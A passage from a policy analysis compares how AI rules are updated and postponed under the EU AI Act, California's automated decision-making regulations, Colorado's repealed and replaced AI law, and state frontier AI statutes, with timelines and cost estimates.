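The European objection period of three or six months is similar in length to the US delay. In the invented US example, White House review and the wait before a rule takes effect lasted five months in total. If task lengths doubled every four months, they would grow by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. The advantage of the European process is that a new threshold needs no vote, so a crowded legislative calendar cannot block it.

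The Commission appears not to have used this advantage. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has proposed a change since then.

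Nothing suggests that Parliament or the Council caused this delay. More than two years passed after the act entered into force, several times as long as even the slow version of the procedure would take. The Commission may have reasons to wait, since companies can plan more easily around a stable threshold. But Article 51 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide, and the Commission does not have to defend the current threshold before Parliament unless it proposes a new one.

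The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a single model without changing the threshold. Under Article 51, it can designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of models with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, could therefore come under these duties without a three-month wait.

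### Eight vetoes of 545 delegated acts

Parliament and the Council have rarely blocked delegated acts on any subject. Kaeding (2017), in *Overriding the European Commission’s rulemaking*, counted 545 delegated acts that the Commission submitted between December 2009 and April 2017. Parliament blocked six and the Council two, or about 1.5% in total.

Parliament considered 33 objections, of which 16 failed in committee and 11 in the full chamber. The six that succeeded concerned subjects such as baby food, cadmium in lighting and a list of countries with weak financial controls. Kaeding had expected the Council to use its veto more often than Parliament, because a few governments can organize more easily than hundreds of members, but he found no significant difference between the two.

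Kaeding gives several reasons why vetoes are rare. Delegated acts are usually technical, and members have only a few months to study one and build a majority. The Commission also dislikes public conflict with Parliament, so a member with a strong objection can often get a change informally. These changes don't appear in a count of vetoes. The Commission's reluctance to change the compute threshold could be another example, but there is no public evidence that it feared a veto.

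One successful objection concerned a numerical threshold. The Commission had proposed a new definition of the nanomaterials that food companies must label, with a cutoff of 50% nano-sized particles. The European Food Safety Authority had recommended a lower cutoff for food, such as 10%. Parliament objected to the higher figure as scientifically unsound, according to Parltrack, a website that follows its work. The Commission could expect a similar objection if it raised the AI Act's compute threshold against the advice of its own scientific panel.

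The record before 2017 may understate the risk for AI. A contested change to the threshold would attract far more attention than most delegated acts, and the developers it affected could afford to lobby every party in Parliament. Even so, opponents would need 361 votes within six months at most. They could not use the objection procedure once the new threshold was in force, even after an election, because the EU has no equivalent of the late-term window in the United States.

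### How the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties

The start dates for the act's duties are not on the Article 97 list, so the Commission could not postpone them by delegated act and needed a new law. On November 19, 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). Parliament approved an agreed text on June 16, 2026, and the Council followed on June 29. They signed it on July 8, 25 days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

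| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, policing and border control | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The legislators blamed late technical standards. The act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, are general, and European standards organizations were supposed to turn them into detailed specifications. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without an approved standard, it has to work out what the law requires and risk a regulator disagreeing.

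The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also cites late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing the duties. The Commission was responsible for some of that guidance. It missed a February 2, 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* reported.

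There was still a reasonable case for postponement. Companies would have had to spend money on compliance before they knew what the standards required, and 27 sets of national authorities, some of them not yet in place, might have applied the law differently. But the decision means a legal deadline can be postponed because a standard is late. Companies often help write technical standards, and those that oppose a requirement now have less reason to finish the relevant standard on time.

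Some effects of the delay will outlast it because the act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus moved that cutoff along with the start dates. It also clarified that a company that sells one unit of a system before the cutoff can keep selling identical units afterwards. A company that launches a hiring tool in the autumn of 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

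### Which threatens the act more?

Amending the AI Act itself has delayed its timetable far more than review of updates has. No veto of an update to the act is known, whereas the Omnibus delayed one of the act's central parts by 12 to 16 months. The legislators took less than eight months to make this change, about as long as a slow delegated act takes. They could also change any part of the law, while the Commission can change only the items listed in Article 97.

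Legislators moved the start dates of the high-risk requirements and eased some duties, but they did not repeal the requirements. Reopening a law can also strengthen it. Legislators used the Omnibus to ban, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

But it is too early to tell whether requirements that have never applied will last. Companies that prepared for August 2026 gained little from doing so, and may wait longer next time. Legislators can also move the new dates, as Colorado's have done more than once with the state's AI law. The Omnibus calls for the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays", but provides no substitute if they are late again.

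The legislators could have reduced this risk by specifying in the original act what would happen if the standards were late. For example, the act could have made the Commission's guidance a temporary standard and protected companies from fines if they followed it in good faith. The duties could then have started on time without leaving companies to guess how to comply.

Voters can at least identify who postponed the duties. The Commission published its proposal, and members of Parliament voted on the result in public. Two party groups, Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists, offered amendments, and Parliament adopted none of them, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The institutions had already agreed on the text in informal talks, so voters can see who supported the agreement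 but not who asked for each concession.

### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. They began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

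These duties probably kept their dates partly because developers did not have to wait for technical standards. The act instead provided for a code of practice, due by May 2, 2025. The code came out in July, about two months late but a few weeks before the duties began. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that the Commission added guidelines for models with systemic risk on July 18. The code was published less than a year after the act's entry into force, whereas some standards for high-risk systems were still missing after nearly two years.

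The code is voluntary. A developer can use it to demonstrate compliance with the act, and the Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Unlike an approved standard, however, it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must show compliance with the act another way.

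The code was probably completed quickly partly because it is voluntary. Parliament and the Council had no objection period, and a developer that disliked a commitment could decline to sign instead of suing to stop it. The code also had a much narrower scope than the standards, which must suit products from medical devices to hiring software. However, a text written quickly can leave many questions open. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to interpret just one of the code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk.

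Elected officials have little control over the code of practice. The original act let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, which would have given national governments a vote in committee. The Omnibus removed that option on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now must consider the views of a board of national representatives and publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. It can therefore accept a revised code quickly, but it could also accept a weaker one without a vote in Parliament or the Council.

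Companies join both the code and the White House accord of September 2026 voluntarily, but the code has more force. A developer that ignores the code must still meet the act's duties and can be fined if it fails, whereas breaking the accord is not illegal. How much this difference matters depends on whether the Commission uses its powers. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve", while President Trump was threatening to retaliate against EU fines on American technology companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

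## California and Colorado rules on automated decisions

Colorado's legislature postponed its 2024 law on high-risk AI, then replaced it with a narrower one before the original had applied to anyone. European legislators also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, but kept them. California's privacy agency spent more than two and a half years writing rules for similar uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and cut many of its own proposals. The main duties in both states begin on January 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they will last.

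### From ballot measure to binding rule in California

In 2020, California voters passed Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The measure also told the agency to write rules letting people opt out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and find out how a business had used it on them, according to a letter from the agency. A five-member board votes on the rules. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. The legislature can amend the measure only in ways that further its privacy purpose, so legislators who disliked the rules could not simply take away the agency's power to write them.

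| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 10, 2023 | The agency asks for early comments |
| November 27, 2023 | It publishes its first ADMT draft |
| August 2024 | It summarizes its cost estimate for the state's Department of Finance |
| November 22, 2024 | It formally proposes the rules |
| May 9, 2025 | It publishes a narrower text |
| July 24, 2025 | The board adopts the rules, 5–0 |
| September 22, 2025 | The Office of Administrative Law approves them |
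| January 1, 2026 | The rules take effect |
| January 1, 2027 | Businesses must comply with the ADMT duties |

About six years will have passed between the mandate and the first binding duty on automated decisionmaking technology. The California Privacy Protection Agency spent 21 months on early drafts and consultation and ten on the formal process, then gave businesses 15 more to comply. Most of the dates come from the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*, and the date of the first draft comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*.

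Legal review took little of that time. The Office of Administrative Law checks whether an agency had the power to issue a rule, showed that it was necessary and wrote it clearly, but does not judge whether the rule is good policy. It approved the package 60 days after the board's vote and 18 days after the Department of Finance signed the final cost statement.

A deadline may have mattered more. The agency had one year from its formal proposal to finish the rules or start again, according to National Law Review (2025). IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit* reported that the board had until November 2025. In California, a long enough delay ends the rulemaking, which a long White House review does not do. This gave opponents a reason to ask for more time and the board a reason to compromise.

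### What the board cut

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan. An employee who understands the recommendation and has the authority to overrule it weighs it against the rest of the application and agrees. The 2024 proposal would probably have covered this case because it included software that substantially facilitates a human decision. The final rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces the human, so the bank would not have to give the applicant a notice or a chance to opt out. The rules would still apply if the employee simply accepted whatever the software recommended.

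| Subject | November 2024 proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Software that substantially facilitates a human decision | Only software that makes decisions without real human involvement |
| Decisions covered | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services | Lending, housing, education, work and health care |
| Profiling | Covered behavioral advertising, public places, and profiling at work or school | No separate ADMT duties for profiling |
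| Training | ADMT duties for some uses of personal data in training | No ADMT duties, though some training still needs a risk assessment |
| Bias checks | To use certain exceptions, a business had to evaluate its system and adopt policies and training | The system must work and must not unlawfully discriminate |
| Adverse decisions | A further notice to the consumer | No further notice |
| Reports to the agency | Shortened versions of risk assessments | The number of assessments and a sworn attestation |

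The California Privacy Protection Agency describes these changes in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, where it says it "may revisit" the definitions of automated decisionmaking technology and significant decision in later rules. The agency also strengthened one notice at commenters' suggestion, so a business must now explain how it will make a decision about a person who opts out.

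California requires a detailed economic assessment of any rule with an impact above $50 million. The first assessment of this package estimated that it would cost $3.5 billion in its first year. Cybersecurity audits accounted for $2.1 billion of this and the duties on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for $0.8 billion, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, which thought these figures were far too low. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported that the May 2025 text cut the estimated first-year total by 64% and the ADMT part by 83%, which would leave the ADMT duties at about $0.14 billion.

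The agency's estimate of the package's ten-year cost fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, but the agency gave up less than that drop implies. Part of the drop came from a new assumption that businesses already follow a cybersecurity framework, which shortened the expected audits. The savings in the ADMT rules, by contrast, came from covering fewer companies. The agency now expects 5,233 businesses to have ADMT duties, a tenth of those its privacy rules cover.

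The assessment also made the ADMT duties look worse than they may be. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) could not find reliable data for valuing the benefits to consumers, so it estimated a dollar value only for reduced cybercrime. All $282 billion of benefits in its final estimate come from the audits and risk assessments. The ADMT duties were therefore listed with a cost of $448 million over ten years and no measured benefit. An AI testing rule would have the same problem because developers can report what the tests cost them, but nobody can put a reliable dollar value on a disaster that the tests might prevent.

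### Tracing the cuts to their causes

The clearest link is between a letter from legislators and the removal of AI from the rules. On February 19, 2025, 14 Assembly members and four senators rejected "the Board's incorrect interpretation that CPPA is somehow authorized to regulate AI", according to Privacy World's *CA Legislators Charge That Privacy Agency AI Rulemaking Is Beyond Its Authority* (2025). The May text no longer used the term "AI". Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits and Risk Assessments* (2025) says the agency dropped the AI provisions to let the legislature weigh in first. The agency itself said it no longer needed to define AI because its rules can apply to personal information whether or not AI processes it.

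The California Chamber of Commerce drafted the legislators' letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule* (2025). Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, the letter's lead signer, confirmed this. Voters could see which elected officials had asked for the change, but the Chamber's role was not public until a reporter asked about it.

Governor Gavin Newsom's influence is harder to trace. In a public letter in the spring of 2025, he warned the board about "unintended consequences" and "substantial costs". He added that his office had already raised these concerns with agency staff "over the last year", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*. The public doesn't know what his office asked for in those discussions. Federal agencies' informal talks with the White House are also missing from the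 public record.

Newsom, the legislators and business groups all complained about cost, so the cuts made to save money cannot be attributed to any one of them. The agency said it narrowed the ADMT definition and moved the compliance date back in response to public comments, and that it made many other cuts to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". Businesses and their representatives had submitted 90% of the comments before the agency held its listening sessions in 2024, according to LAist.

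Some of the pressure came from within the agency, where board member Alastair Mactaggart thought the proposal exceeded the agency's authority. Consumer Watchdog's critical account, *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*, treats his doubts as the start of the retreat. The threat of litigation may also have contributed. Daily Journal's *Tech industry clashes with California privacy agency over AI data rules* reports that several commenters warned of court challenges to the unrevised rules.

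Unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups opposed the cuts but did not prevent them. In EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025), they urged the board to follow the voters' instructions and use its "proper democratic authority". The cuts also failed to win over the main opponent, CalChamber. On the day of the vote, CalChamber (2025) predicted "significant harm" to the state's economy and accused the board of seemingly ignoring Newsom and the legislators.

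### Colorado repeals a law before it applies

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act on May 17, 2024. It would have required developers and business users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Business users would also have had to manage the systems' risks and assess their impact. The act allowed Attorney General Phil Weiser to write rules but did not require him to, and he does not appear to have finished any.

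The legislature delayed the start date from February to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and on April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Weiser also said he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

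Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, almost two years after he signed the original. The new law drops the duty of care, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It also ends the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), which credits the changes to a bipartisan legislative committee. The remaining requirements are mostly notice, recordkeeping and human review. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported that Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

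Voters could more easily follow how Colorado scaled back its rules than how California did, because Colorado's legislators voted on the changes and the governor signed them. No elected official voted on California's cuts.

The new Colorado law is still broader than the California rules in one important way. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice, so it would probably cover the bank in the earlier example. Weiser's proposed rules would also require the bank to explain a refusal within 30 days, much like the notice that California dropped. But the proposal left open exactly when an influence is too small to count, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026).

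This time the attorney general had to write rules, and he moved quickly. Weiser published a proposal on August 11, 89 days after the signing, released a revised draft on October 6, and held the formal hearing on October 26. It is unconfirmed whether he has adopted the final rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months to comply and complained that the state had not estimated the cost (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, according to EPIC.

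Weiser offered businesses only a statement that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that the statement would not bind later enforcement decisions. The objection has some merit, because Weiser's term ends in January 2027, days after the law takes effect. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law.

### Colorado's yearly rule bill

Weiser's rules will also expire unless the legislature extends them. Any rule that a Colorado agency adopts between November 1 and the following October 31 expires the next May 15 without an extension. Legislators normally pass one bill a year that extends all the new rules except those it lists. Their lawyers review the rules beforehand, mainly to check that each agency stayed within its statutory power.

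If Weiser adopts the ADMT rules after October 31, 2026, they will expire on May 15, 2028 unless that year's bill extends them. The legislature could drop a single requirement from the bill without debating the rest of the rules. Opponents would have about 16 months of experience with the rules, which could make their objections better informed than complaints about a draft.

This approval requirement applies after a rule takes effect, so it does not delay the rule's first version. A rule could still lapse because the legislature did not pass the bill, as happened in Idaho, and a business might put off expensive changes until it knew the result. For frontier AI, a similar procedure would let a regulator require new tests immediately and have legislators vote on them a year or two later.

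### Who updates the scope of the state frontier AI laws

Like Congress, California and New York have had to decide whether an agency or the legislature changes the coverage threshold for frontier AI.

California's SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations every year from 2027 updating the definition of a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. The agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the law would still have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million for certain modified versions. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

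In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, which gives the legislature the final say over changes to its main definitions. The Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but legislators have to turn them into a bill. New York's RAISE Act instead lets an office in the state's financial regulator write rules. The Future of Privacy Forum, which compared the state laws with the draft Great American AI Act, likens this to the draft's provision letting the commerce secretary write implementing rules. Rulemaking power usually lets an agency fill in details but not change a number set in the law.

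| Law | Who proposes a new compute threshold | Who must agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | Board of Frontier Models | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Department of Technology | Legislature and governor | First recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Probably a legislator | Legislature and governor | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

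No recommendations under SB 53 or rules under the RAISE Act appear to be public yet.

The earlier hypothetical model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, falls below the 10²⁶ threshold in both states' laws. Under SB 53, a recommendation made on January 1, 2027 could become a bill that year, but an ordinary California law would not take effect until January 2028. If the SB 1047 regulators had taken ten months, as the privacy agency did from formal proposal to legal approval, they would have been only slightly faster, but they would not have needed a vote in the legislature.

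The ADMT rules also suggest that an agency with that power would still have faced political pressure. The privacy agency had a mandate from voters and a board that no single official controlled, yet it dropped its AI provisions after 18 legislators and the governor objected. A frontier AI board with appointees from the governor and legislature would probably have received similar letters before lowering a threshold.

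### Are the narrower California rules sturdier?

The best argument for narrowing the rules is that it removed the parts most likely to fail in court. The objection that the agency lacked authority was strongest against the AI provisions, because the ballot measure did not mention AI. If a challenge to them had succeeded, the court might have struck down other duties too, as happened with the FTC's click-to-cancel rule.

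Narrowing the rules did not remove every ground for a lawsuit, however. In its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that even the cheaper version unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. The agency also gave up the protections that the dropped duties would have provided, even if the remaining rules last.

Unlike California's rules, Colorado's 2024 act was a statute, put a broad duty of care on developers, and faced a federal lawsuit before it took effect. Any of these differences could explain its repeal, so the repeal may not have resulted from a failure to narrow the act in time.

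Comparing rules within the California package would be more informative. The same board adopted the ADMT duties and the cybersecurity audits on the same day, but it narrowed the ADMT duties far more. If narrowing protects rules, courts and later boards should leave the ADMT duties alone more often than the audits. The test would be imperfect, because the agency narrowed the ADMT duties most where opposition was strongest, and that opposition may continue. The test could start soon, since Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and his successor will be able to appoint board members.

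The rules could also remain in force while businesses avoid them. A company can avoid the ADMT duties by having a trained employee review each decision, with the power to change it. Consumers get some benefit from this if the review is real. A company that lets the review become a formality is breaking the rules, but the agency may find that hard to prove.

By April 1, 2028, businesses must report how many risk assessments they have carried out for each type of activity, including significant decisions made with automated decision-making technology (ADMT). If far fewer than the expected 5,233 businesses report any assessments for ADMT, the agency could check whether the others stopped using such systems, added real human review, or failed to comply.
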